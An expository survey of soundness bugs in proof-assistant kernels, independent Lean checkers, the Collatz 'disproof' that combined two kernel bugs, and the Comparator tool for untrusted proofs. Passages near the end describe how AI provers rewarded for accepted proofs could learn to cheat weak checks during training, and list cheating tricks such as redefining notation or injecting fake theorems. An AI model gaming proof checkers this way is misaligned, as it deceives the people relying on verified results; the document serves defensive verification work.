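A third advisory from a security firm, VulnCheck's *coq and rocq prover print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*, concerns a user who switches off Rocq's universe checks and proves `False` that way. Rocq allows this, but its report of a theorem's assumptions should mention that the checks were off, and in one situation the report omitted it. The developers had already listed this among their six open bugs, with a note that coqchk rejects the resulting file. Anyone counting security advisories would have recorded it as a new bug in 2026.

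### Isabelle and the HOL systems

After surveying broken proofs and provers in a January 2026 post, Paulson recommended HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He writes that Isabelle has had more bugs than those two, but still few, and far fewer than "certain other systems". Two of the Isabelle failures are notable because neither was a mistake in a rule of inference.

One soundness bug was in Isabelle/HOL's check for circular definitions. In a HOL system a definition amounts to a new axiom, so the system has to make sure that no constant is defined in terms of itself. Isabelle's check followed dependencies from one constant to another but missed those that ran through types, which users can define by saying which values belong to them. A constant could therefore depend on a type whose members depended on that same constant. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in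 *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015) that this was enough to derive a contradiction. They gave a stricter check that follows both kinds of dependency, and proved that definitions which pass it cannot make the logic inconsistent.

The other bug came to light in 2025, in Isabelle code that evaluates an expression and turns the answer into a theorem without going through the kernel. An abstract type of theorems protects only against code that has to use the kernel's inference rules, and Isabelle has a few features that bypass them for speed.

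Paulson's argument for small kernels needs a qualification. Even a system that derives its inductive types and recursive functions from its basic logic has to accept definitions, and its users still want fast computation. Both caused soundness problems in Isabelle, and fast computation also caused them in Rocq.

### An AI search in March 2026

All the bugs in Rocq's list date from when people looked for them by hand. In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, use hints from experts to search several proof checkers for ways to prove `False`. This task suits a model because it is easy to tell whether a checker has accepted a proof of `False`.

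The model found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, which are Lean checkers written separately from the official kernel.

The difference between seven and zero reflects unequal hints as well as the number of bugs, so it does not show that Lean's kernel is the most reliable. A good hint can send a model straight to suspect code that it would otherwise have to find among thousands of lines. A fair comparison would need hints of similar quality and the same computing budget for each system. Even then, it would measure how easily one particular model finds bugs.

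Each of the seven proofs shows that `False` could be proved in Rocq, regardless of how much help the model had. This search's failure to find a proof in Lean is much weaker evidence, and developments in Lean over the next few months showed how little it meant.

### Lean's fixes of July and August 2026

Lean had a few borderline cases before then. In October, Carneiro (2023) pointed out in *soundness bug* that Lean could accept the result of a compiled program as a fact without listing any axiom for it. If the program's answer was random, two runs could give contradictory facts. He suggested making the feature an axiom so that it would appear in the axiom report.

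In January 2026 James E. Hanson posted a bogus proof of Fermat's last theorem on the Lean community's chat forum. He had sent the kernel a declaration containing an invalid natural number, and the kernel had not checked that the number was valid. Hanson said he did not know whether this counted as a soundness bug, since the proof relied on hacking Lean's environment to submit something malformed.

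His doubt comes up again with most of the later bugs. Exploiting them requires a hostile metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and builds declarations, here to fool the kernel. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from authors who might cheat. It has the exported proof checked separately. A bug is more serious if the bad proof survives this export, because the recommended precaution then fails.

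The release notes for Lean 4.32.1, dated 22 July, cover a bug of the less serious kind, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. When the kernel examines the body of a function, it replaces the function's argument with a temporary variable. No finished declaration should still contain one. The kernel checked this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for opaque definitions, whose values other proofs cannot unfold. According to the notes, the bug gave attackers no new capability, since a hostile metaprogram in the same process already had more direct methods of attack.

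Six days later came a patch for bug #14576, the one behind a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and this bug did survive export, as the notes for Lean 4.32.2 acknowledge. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, then list twelve changes to the kernel, including both of these fixes. They class five of the twelve as fixes for soundness bugs and a sixth as a fix for a possible one:

| What the kernel failed to check or enforce | First fixed in | Did a bad proof survive export? |
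|---|---|---|
| That an opaque definition contains no leftover temporary variables | 4.32.1 | No |
| The types of certain arguments that vanish when the kernel copies a nested type | 4.32.2 | Yes |
| Leftover temporary variables in further places (a possible soundness bug) | 4.33.0 | No |
| Soundness across Lean's module system, which controls what one file can see of another | 4.33.0 | No |
| Whether a universe level might turn out to be that of propositions | 4.33.0 | Yes |
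| That users' names do not clash with the kernel's own names for its copies of nested types | 4.33.0 | No |

The universe check matters because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. This is harmless for proofs, but treating numbers the same way would make 0 equal to 1. So the kernel restricts what anyone can extract from a proof, and to apply the restriction it has to know which types are propositions. But a level such as $\max(u, v)$ is the level of propositions when both variables are zero and a higher level otherwise, so the kernel has to allow for either case.

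The other six changes were precautions; the developers knew of no way to exploit the old behaviour. For example, the kernel now compares an extra name when it compares two accesses to a record's field, and it checks the types of temporary variables sooner.

### From September on

Lean's developers shipped more kernel and runtime fixes in a patch release, Lean 4.33.1, on 21 August. The notes for Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, describe the three routes to `False` that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. All three need deliberately constructed input, so someone who only compiles their own source code would not run into them.

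One of these bugs shows that incompleteness in a kernel can contribute to unsoundness. Lean's kernel sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so it can confirm that $a = b$ and $b = c$ but not that $a = c$. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and treated everything in a group as equal. Its result for $a$ and $c$ therefore depended on whether it had already compared them with $b$. Selsam's input used this behaviour to produce a recursor whose type did not match its computation rule. Because the same comparison could give different results, the developers replaced the groups with a record of individual pairs.

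Another bug was in the test for whether a type is a proposition. The kernel has to compute the type's universe for this test, and sometimes that computation gets stuck. When it did, the kernel treated the type as not being a proposition, when it should have rejected the term. As a result, it did not apply the restriction on what can be extracted from proofs. According to the release notes, nanoda also accepted the bogus proof.

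The last of the three was in Lean's runtime, which keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory but did not check the count for overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to corrupt the kernel's data. Lean 4.34.0 also blocks builds with older versions of GMP, the library it uses for very large numbers, because bugs in those versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

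Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (9 September 2026) exploited another fault, this one outside the kernel. In October, de Moura announced that Lean 4.35.0 can recheck a project with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, whereas the normal kernel might continue and give a wrong answer.

### What a low count shows

Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, lists every Lean 4 version up to 4.31.0 as affected by the July bug, #14576, so Lean's kernel had at least one exploitable bug, and probably several, when Stérin's search found none. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, part of a public test suite for Lean checkers, records that version 4.28.0, from early 2026, already accepted a bogus proof based on the stuck universe computation.

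Finding no bugs in a search is weak evidence that a kernel is sound. If a search finds each bug with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the kernel has $k$ bugs, the search finds nothing with probability $(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, that is about 0.59, so a kernel with five soundness bugs would pass more often than not. Nobody knows $p$ for a real search, and it changes quickly as the models improve.

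Lean's release notes recorded eight confirmed soundness bugs between 22 July and 14 September, including one in the runtime. At its average rate, Rocq's list would take almost three years to grow by that many. Lean's count rose so quickly because people with strong models started looking for bugs, so it isn't evidence that Lean's kernel is many times worse than Rocq's or that it suddenly got worse in July.

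The number of users also affects how many soundness bugs are found. A large community runs into more unusual cases and has more people who can recognise a bug. A little-used checker could therefore have no recorded soundness bugs simply because hardly anyone has tried it.

The number of known soundness bugs also depends on what a project records. Rocq's developers list bugs that affect only coqchk, bugs with no worked-out exploit, and even one that was probably harmless. A project that recorded only demonstrated proofs of `False` would have a shorter list for the same code. Reporting channels also affect the count. Brossard complained that Lean had no published security policy and had not turned on private vulnerability reports. Recording bugs as openly as Rocq does makes a system look worse when totals are compared, but it gives users a much better basis for judging it.

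The locations of the bugs are more informative than their number. In both Rocq and Lean, they cluster around universe levels, inductive types or recursion, and the computation that decides whether two expressions are equal. HOL Light's kernel has no universes or inductive types and does far less computing. This supports Paulson's view that a kernel with fewer features has fewer places for undetected bugs. The evidence is not conclusive, because people also tend to search where they already expect trouble.

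Many entries in Rocq's list also have a rating for how likely a user is to trigger the bug by accident. Several are rated low because an exploit would need a special plugin or a hand-crafted file. The ratings are sensible for honest authors, who will not write such a plugin by chance, but a low rating is little reassurance against an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs.

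## Independently written checkers and what agreement between them shows

A soundness bug in one kernel does no harm if a second checker without that bug rejects the same proof. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), Mario Carneiro discusses three ways to gain confidence in a kernel: testing it, rewriting it independently, or proving it correct. He thinks testing works better for frequent, minor faults. Soundness bugs are rare and tend to be in places nobody tested because the developer never thought of the error, but someone writing a second kernel might think of it.

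### Exporting a proof and checking it again

Lean stores complete proof terms, so a user can check them with an independently written program. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the procedure. Its author, Chris Bailey, also wrote nanoda, the main external checker.

1. An exporter writes the theorem, its proof and every declaration they depend on to a plain text file.
2. The external checker parses the file into names, universe levels, expressions and declarations.
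3. Starting from an empty environment, it goes through the declarations in order. For each one it makes sure that the name is new, that the stated type really is a type, and that no temporary variables are left over.
4. It checks each proof term against its theorem's statement, as Lean's own kernel does, and checks the constructors and recursor of each inductive type.
5. It prints the statements the user asks for, so that a person can see what it has checked.

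The file is very long-winded. The proof of `swap` above contains the expression `And.right h`, and each part of that expression gets its own numbered entry. In simplified notation:

```
name 7  : And.right
expr 12 : the constant with name 7
expr 13 : variable 2                  (A)
expr 14 : variable 1                  (B)
expr 15 : variable 0                  (h)
expr 16 : apply expr 12 to expr 13
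expr 17 : apply expr 16 to expr 14
expr 18 : apply expr 17 to expr 15
```

The file spells out A and B, which the Lean user can omit, and refers to variables by counting outwards from the innermost one. In a forum discussion that Breitner opened (*Lean Kernel Arena*, 2026), James E. Hanson gave the example of a one-line lemma about adding natural numbers whose export is 572 lines long.

Users don't have to trust the exporter, because if it drops or changes something, either the recheck fails or the printed statement differs from the one they wanted. They do have to trust the checker's parser and printer, since a mistake in either could make one theorem look like another. Exporting also keeps Lean's metaprograms from reaching the checker, because the file contains only declarations and no code to run. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post about a bet between two formal-methods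 practitioners, describes the file as a "narrow, inert channel" between attacker and defender.

The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the external checker, and whatever the checker runs on. Bailey suggests picturing several checkers as overlapping circles in a Venn diagram. A user who runs all of them only has to trust that the region where all the circles overlap contains no soundness problem.

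Lean 4 had no independent checker for some time. In September 2023 Sebastian Ullrich, one of its developers, told a forum user who was considering writing one that he knew of none, although nanoda had some partial support. He added that writing one would inevitably mean consulting the official kernel's C++ code, because the available documents gave the type system's rules but not how to implement them. The following January, Bailey (2024) announced in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)* that nanoda, which he wrote in Rust, could check Lean 4 exports. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, had supported the work.

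### Rechecking in other proof assistants

Rocq's coqchk rechecks Rocq's compiled files in a separate process, without tactics or plugins. This protects users well against a rogue plugin or a damaged file. It protects them less well against a mistake in a typing rule, because recent versions of coqchk reuse much of the kernel's type-checking code. Coqchk leaves out Rocq's fast evaluators, so it avoids their many bugs.

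The HOL systems don't keep their proofs, so checking one in another system requires recording each inference as the kernel makes it. Joe Hurd's OpenTheory is a file format for these recordings. Each file is a list of instructions for a simple stack machine, and another HOL system replays them through its own kernel. HOL4 users can therefore import a theorem from HOL Light without having to trust HOL Light. Mark Adams wrote HOL Zero, a small and heavily commented HOL system, partly as a trustworthy system for replaying proofs from the larger ones. He took unusual care over its parser and printer and offered a cash bounty for soundness bugs.

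Dedukti accepts proofs from different logics. It implements the same calculus as Färber's small checker, in which users can add rewrite rules that describe another system's logic. Researchers have written translators into it from HOL, Rocq and other systems. The rewrite rules act as axioms, so a reader has to trust them as well as the checker. A wrong rule could make a false theorem provable even if Dedukti has no bugs.

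Metamath's checkers probably have the best claim to independence. Different people have written verifiers for it in C, C++, Java, Python and Rust, among other languages, and the maintainers of its main library run several of them on proposed changes. Metamath's rules are short and written down, so someone can write a verifier from the specification without looking at another one, whereas Ullrich expected people writing Lean checkers to read the official code.

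### The Lean Kernel Arena

In January 2026, Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of tests. It had five checkers in February, seven in March and 36 entries by late November. The tests also grew, from the 49 invalid and 102 valid proofs recorded in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, which is about an earlier entry, to 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs in November.

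Another 30 tests have no expected answer. One of them, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, contains an odd inductive type that nobody has managed to use to prove `False`. The official kernel rejects it and nanoda accepts it. Disagreement between checkers is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that either is unsound. Breitner wondered in February whether the specification was simply the official kernel, including all its incompleteness and strange corner cases.

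The arena ranks entries by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by how fast they check Mathlib. An entry can also decline a test, and crashes and timeouts count as declining. Some of the November results:

| Entry | Language | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
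| official kernel | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 min |
| nanobruijn | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 13.1 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 min |
| kiota | Rust | 95 / 0 / 2 | 147 / 0 / 3 | 36.8 min |
| mini | Lean | 76 / 0 / 21 | 105 / 0 / 45 | did not finish |
| rpylean | Python | 93 / 4 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 96 s |

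Declined tests do not count as errors, so a checker can rank well by attempting little. Mini, which Breitner wrote as a deliberately naive kernel, declined 66 tests and still ranks above lean4lean, which attempted everything but wrongly rejected seven valid proofs. The fastest entry, nano-lean, checked Mathlib in 63 seconds and got every test with an expected answer right. (The times are estimates from instruction counts.)

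Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted no invalid proof, and 15 of those rejected all 97. But these are not 27 independent opinions:

- Lean4lean is a port. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from the official kernel, probably with some of the same bugs, and "not really an independent implementation".
- Nanobruijn is a fork of nanoda. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, the AI model Claude wrote all the changes to the code.
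- Several entries are variants of one program, such as kefir and kefir-wasm, or the official kernel's release and nightly versions.
- Con-leche, con-ron and con-agua are written in Lean, Rust and assembly language, yet they decline exactly the same nine tests. This suggests a common design, which a list of programming languages would not reveal.

Kiota's author, by contrast, wrote it from scratch, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* states that it is not a fork of nanoda. Kiota also derives some facts about recursors that the export file also supplies, so false values in those fields cannot lead it to a wrong result.

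Writing the tests exposed faults in both nanoda and lean4lean. Anyone can download all 97 invalid proofs and most of the valid ones, which is very helpful to checker authors. But it also lets an author, or an AI model writing the checker, keep changing the program until every test passes. A perfect score then shows that the checker handles known mistakes.

Agreement between checkers is much weaker evidence about unknown mistakes than about known ones. In February 2026, Breitner reported that Lean's official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda had each passed every test at some point, though not all three at the same time. Stérin's AI search broke both nanoda and lean4lean in March, and the official kernel was broken in July.

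### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts a randomly chosen bad proof with probability $p$. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability $p^2$. With $p = 1/1000$, that is one in a million, which is why a second checker seems to add so much assurance.

If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

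With the same $p$ and a correlation of 0.1, the probability that both checkers make a mistake is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if their mistakes were independent. When $p$ is small, this probability is close to $\rho p$, so the benefit of the second checker depends almost entirely on how much its mistakes differ from the first's.

Adding more checkers doesn't remove a shared cause of error. Suppose that 5% of each checker's errors come from a misunderstanding that all the authors share, and the rest are independent. With $n$ checkers, the probability that all of them accept a bad proof is roughly

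$$0.05\,p + (0.95\,p)^n.$$

For $p = 1/1000$ this stays at about one in 20,000, whether there are three checkers or 36.

Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the bogus proof that used the stuck universe computation, although Bailey had written nanoda separately and in another language. The developers may have made the same mistake because it is easy to make, or because one followed the other's code. It isn't clear from the release notes which happened.

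### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several versions of safety-critical software side by side and taking a vote among their outputs, and their reliability estimates assumed independent failures.

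Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

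Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was wrong on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 130 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They found that some of the shared failures came from the same logical mistakes and others from different mistakes in the same difficult cases, such as unusual arrangements of points.

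A second program was still well worth having. The experiment's counts imply that a typical program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a typical pair failed together on about 13, an improvement by a factor of about 50. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been nearly 2,000. The experiment covered one small problem, and neither factor carries over to proof checkers, but there is no obvious reason why kernel authors would be immune to the same effect.

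The arena's November results show a similar pattern. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, for 29 errors in total. Six of the nine failed the same test, which concerns the computation rules of recursors for nested types. Leaving out variants of the same program, pairs of entries accepted the same invalid proof in 23 cases, compared with about three if the errors had fallen at random on the 97 tests. Some of these entries may share code that their names don't reveal, and some tests are harder than others. Knight and Leveson also gave the second explanation, that programmers make mistakes in the same places because those places are difficult.

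### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The calculations so far cover accidental errors. A deliberate attack can get past more than one kernel without a shared bug. In July 2026, a proof got past two kernels by using a different bug in each. Four months earlier, de Moura had argued that the variety of Lean kernels also protects against attacks, because an attacker would need to find the same bug in every kernel to get a false theorem past them all.

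The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a proof checker with a machine-checked correctness proof, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the stunt as a cheeky part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle. The disproof contained no unfinished steps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

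The bug in Lean's kernel, #14576, was in its treatment of nested inductive types. This harmless example has the right shape:

```
inductive Box (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | box : α → Box α n

inductive E where
  | mk : Box E 7 → E
```

A `Box` stores a value of type α and nothing that involves n, so n is a phantom parameter. The kernel makes a temporary copy of `Box`, as it does of `List` for a tree that contains a list of trees. The copy, here called `BoxE`, has a constructor of type `E → BoxE`. The 7 does not appear in the copy, so the kernel never checked that it was a natural number. A metaprogram that sent its declaration straight to the kernel could therefore replace the 7 with a nonsensical expression.

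Lean's kernel would have missed any nonsensical expression in that position, but nanoda did check it, so the proof needed an expression that nanoda would wrongly accept. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which preserves the exploit, that expression was a malformed projection. A projection takes a field out of a record, and this one treated a value of one record type as if it belonged to an unrelated type. The old version of nanoda did not verify the name of the record type in a projection. Once the expression was accepted, E could be used to prove `False`, from which any statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

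According to de Moura's postmortem, Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had a fix about a week before anyone reported the Lean one. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the original, so using it as a third checker would have added nothing here.

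The postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the exploit needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. On 25 July, a current nanoda would have rejected the proof, but a current Lean would still have accepted it because Lean's fix came three days later.

This defence depends on lucky timing. Until about a week before Gopinathan's report, the newest versions of both programs had the bugs that Kumar's proof later combined, so anyone who knew of both could have fooled a careful user whose software was up to date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug.

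The two bugs may also have been less separate than de Moura's account suggests. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* reports that Lean's kernel had both the fault with nested types and a missing check on the record type in projections. De Moura places the projection fault only in nanoda. If VulnCheck is right, the kernels shared a mistake, though the exploit against Lean still relied on the unchecked parameter.

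### Why an attacker can beat the product

The probability $p^2$ applies to bad proofs submitted at random. Suppose checkers A and B each accept one bad proof in a million, independently of each other. Someone trying random proofs would need about $10^{12}$ attempts to find one that both accept. An attacker can instead search for a weakness in each checker separately, then build a proof that uses both weaknesses. Each search takes about a million attempts, so the total is about two million.

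The circles in Bailey's Venn diagram can be read as sets of bugs or as sets of files that each checker wrongly accepts, but only an overlap between files matters to the user. Lean and the old nanoda did overlap in this sense, because a single file could exploit a bug in each checker, even if the two checkers had no bug in common.

However, a bug in checker A and a bug in checker B can't always be combined into one attack. An attacker can't put the trick for A in one declaration and the trick for B in another, because each checker would reject the declaration meant for the other. Bug #14576 was unusually easy to combine with a bug in nanoda because Lean's kernel skipped an expression entirely, so the attacker could choose that expression to fool nanoda. According to Lean's release notice, the nature of the bug made such combinations possible. Two bugs that each required a very specific expression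 in the same place might be impossible to combine.

So de Moura's March argument was too strong, but a weaker version holds. An attacker needs a set of bugs that work together, with at least one for every checker the user runs. Let $q$ be the probability that an attacker knows a usable bug in any given checker. If the bugs always work together and the probabilities are independent, the attacker can beat $n$ checkers with probability $q^n$. With $q = 1/2$, the probability is a quarter for two checkers and just under 1% for seven. It would be lower if the bugs didn't always work together. But unlike a random error, an attack that works once works every time.

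$q$ was probably not small in the summer of 2026, given how many bugs people found in both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The chances for different checkers are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker can use a strong model to look for bugs in each checker in turn. Attackers can also learn from a public fix exactly what is wrong with the previous version, so $q$ is close to 1 for anyone who has not updated.

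Forks and ports add little to $n$. A bug that predates a fork is probably in both branches, and the official kernel and lean4lean counted as one checker for bug #14576. A small kernel with a different design, written without reference to the official code, would add much more than another fast variant of nanoda. Such a kernel may also disagree more often over unusual but valid proofs, and investigating those disagreements takes time. In slides from June 2026, Lean (2026) presented disagreement as a benefit because it exposes bugs that neither kernel would catch alone.

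After the Collatz case, Lean's developers made nanoda run by default on the public site for Comparator, their tool for proofs from untrusted authors. They also began tracking nanoda's updates daily and offered support to people who write new kernels. In the bet about Lean soundness bugs, the participant who expects the defenders to win raises the possibility that so many different kernels will exist that no AI could get a single false proof past them all. He does not count on this, and puts more weight on people inspecting a suspicious proof in other ways. He uses Kumar's example, in which someone writes the bad declaration as ordinary Lean source and the elaborator reports an error before the declaration reaches the kernel.

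## Checking a proof whose author may be cheating

Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture attacked the kernels, but it is usually easier to cheat by changing what the kernel receives or what the reader sees. The reader can then believe something false even though the kernel works perfectly.

Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, listed the tricks he knew of. A cheat could:

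- change the meaning of the notation in the theorem's statement;
- use a debugging option to switch off the kernel's check;
- write a metaprogram that puts a fake theorem straight into Lean's environment;
- crash Lean at the right moment, so that the theorem never reaches the environment and a recheck finds nothing to reject;
- exploit compiled evaluation, in which Lean runs a program and takes its answer as an axiom;
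- exploit a bug in the axiom report, so that the report leaves out axioms the proof uses.

Lean's editor shows a blue double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The Lean Language Reference describes this as enough for everyday work among honest authors. But the tick also appears when the proof relies on an earlier lemma whose own proof is unfinished, and it is weak evidence if the file's author has tampered with Lean. For proofs that may be malicious, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator.

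### How Comparator works

Henrik Böving of the Lean FRO wrote Comparator to judge AI systems in a series of mathematics competitions. People were trying early versions in late 2025, and Lean FRO's *About* dates the public launch to June 2026. Comparator keeps the person who asks for a proof separate from the person who supplies it. Suppose someone offers a prize for a proof of `swap`, the theorem that A and B together imply B and A.

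1. The prize-giver writes a trusted challenge file, which states the theorem and has the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. A configuration file names the theorem and the axioms that a proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones.

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := sorry
```

2. A contestant sends a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator assumes that this file could be arbitrarily hostile.
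3. Compiling a Lean file runs any metaprograms in it, so Comparator compiles the solution inside a sandbox. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lake*, which documents the current version, code in the sandbox cannot see the user's home directory, can write only to the project's build folder, and has no network access during the build.
4. A separate program, also in a sandbox, converts the compiled solution into the plain text format that independent checkers read. Comparator never loads the compiled solution itself.
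5. Comparator compares the two versions of the statement, along with every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. They have to match symbol for symbol, so it rejects even a harmless rewording.
6. It looks for axioms that the configuration does not permit.
7. Lean's kernel checks the exported solution from the beginning. At first users could add nanoda as a second kernel. A "paranoid" option now adds five more checkers to Lean's own, and all six have to accept the proof.

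If the contestant has redefined ∧ to mean "or", the exported solution contains `Or` where the challenge has `And`, and step 5 rejects it. Keeping the name `And` and changing its definition doesn't help, because Comparator compares the definitions too. If a metaprogram has added a fake theorem to the environment, the theorem fails at step 7.

Böving said in October 2025 that the steps after the export took only 176 lines of code. A recent proof of an Erdős problem took 20 seconds to check on one processor core. That is fast enough for a final check but too slow for reinforcement learning, where expensive hardware sits idle until the checker has determined which proofs to reward, so developers have a reason to use faster, weaker checks in training. Rute warned that models could learn to exploit those checks, perhaps so rarely that nobody would notice. He had no measurements to support this,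 but the concern is reasonable. Running Comparator at the end can catch cheating in a published proof, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning to cheat during training.

### What Comparator takes for granted

The manual lists seven assumptions behind Comparator's verdict:

- The challenge file and everything it imports are correct.
- The project's build settings and the packages it depends on are trustworthy.
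- The build starts clean, with no files left over from an earlier one.
- The sandbox is available, which at present means running Linux.
- Comparator is not running with administrator rights.
- No soundness problem makes all the chosen kernels accept the same bad proof.
- The solution does not exploit an unknown weakness in the machine's other software or its hardware.

According to the manual's chapter on validating proofs, Lean's logic and Comparator's own code must also be sound. Bug #14576 made the assumption about kernels false for anyone who ran only Lean's kernel.

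The clean build is the assumption that users are most likely to break by accident. If someone has already compiled the solution outside the sandbox, its code could have rewritten the challenge file. In the forum thread *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev objected that he compiles a solution many times while working on it. Rute suggested keeping the challenge somewhere safe, such as a public repository, and bringing it together with the solution on a fresh machine for the final check.

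Few people were doing even that much. Alexeev, who has worked on many AI proofs of Erdős problems, said he checked his results by hand or with his own script, which was "definitely easily exploitable". A developer of ByteDance's Seed-Prover said his team had not used Comparator either. By August 2026 Anthropic was publishing formal proofs that had passed Comparator, but adoption is still patchy. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically run the tests it recommends for AI-generated code.

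### The malformed number of January 2026

Two older tools do part of Comparator's job. Lean4checker reruns the kernel on the declarations in Lean's compiled files, which catches theorems that a metaprogram added without a check. It has no challenge file, so it cannot check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. SafeVerify builds on lean4checker and compares a submission with a trusted target. The *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists uses such as checking some entries on a leaderboard for AI provers and judging submissions for theorem bounties.

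| | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the statement with a trusted one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restricts the axioms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compiles the submission in a sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| What it reads | Compiled files | Compiled files | A text export |

The last row explains why Hanson's bogus proof of Fermat's last theorem got past the first two tools but not Comparator. In the forum thread *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), Böving explained that the kernel's fast arithmetic code gave contradictory answers when it compared the proof's malformed natural number with an ordinary one. Lean's compiled files can store such an object as it is in memory, so lean4checker and SafeVerify loaded the malformed number and their kernel gave the same contradictory answers.

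Comparator first had the number written out as text, which gave the digits of an ordinary number, 4,294,967,296. Reading that text back produced a valid object, so the contradictory comparisons were no longer both true, and the kernel rejected the proof.

SafeVerify's developer published a fix within six hours. The tool was meant to ban the kind of unsafe definition that the proof relied on, but it looked for such definitions only after an earlier step had removed them. Böving thought the problem went well beyond one bad number, because a compiled Lean file is full of pointers that Lean follows without checking. A skilled attacker could probably craft a file that corrupts the kernel's memory in other ways. In his view, everyday Lean is a fast path for well-meaning users, and making it safe against hostile files would be very hard or impossible. He suspected that Rocq's kernel had the same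 weakness, since it also does not check that the objects it receives are well formed.

### Answers from compiled code

Users turn to compiled evaluation when a calculation is too long for the kernel. The reader then has to trust Lean's compiler and also the fast compiled versions that libraries often attach to functions, because Lean doesn't require a proof that a fast version agrees with the definition the kernel uses. If the two give different answers for even one input, a user can prove one answer through the kernel and the other by compiled evaluation, and derive a contradiction.

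Trail of Bits, a security firm, found such a disagreement while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The function extracts part of a text string. When the requested position was extremely far past the end of the string, the logical definition returned an empty string but the compiled code returned the whole original. The same text was therefore both empty and not empty, and this contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's last theorem in a few lines. According to Trail of Bits, Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days later.

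The blue ticks appeared beside this proof, but the axiom report showed an extra axiom for the compiled calculation. Comparator, with its usual settings, would have rejected the proof because of that axiom. An independent checker cannot determine whether such an axiom is true because it does not have Lean's compiler.

Lean's axiom report used to list the same general axiom for every compiled calculation. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that gives each calculation its own axiom, and a user can click on the axiom's name to jump to the line that produced it. A reader who distrusts one calculation can now see exactly what its axiom states and try to prove that statement another way.

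### A verified compression library

Compiled code raises a related problem when the theorem is about a program that people will run. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, together with proofs in Lean that it works. One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d \quad\text{for all data } d \text{ smaller than 1 GB.}$$

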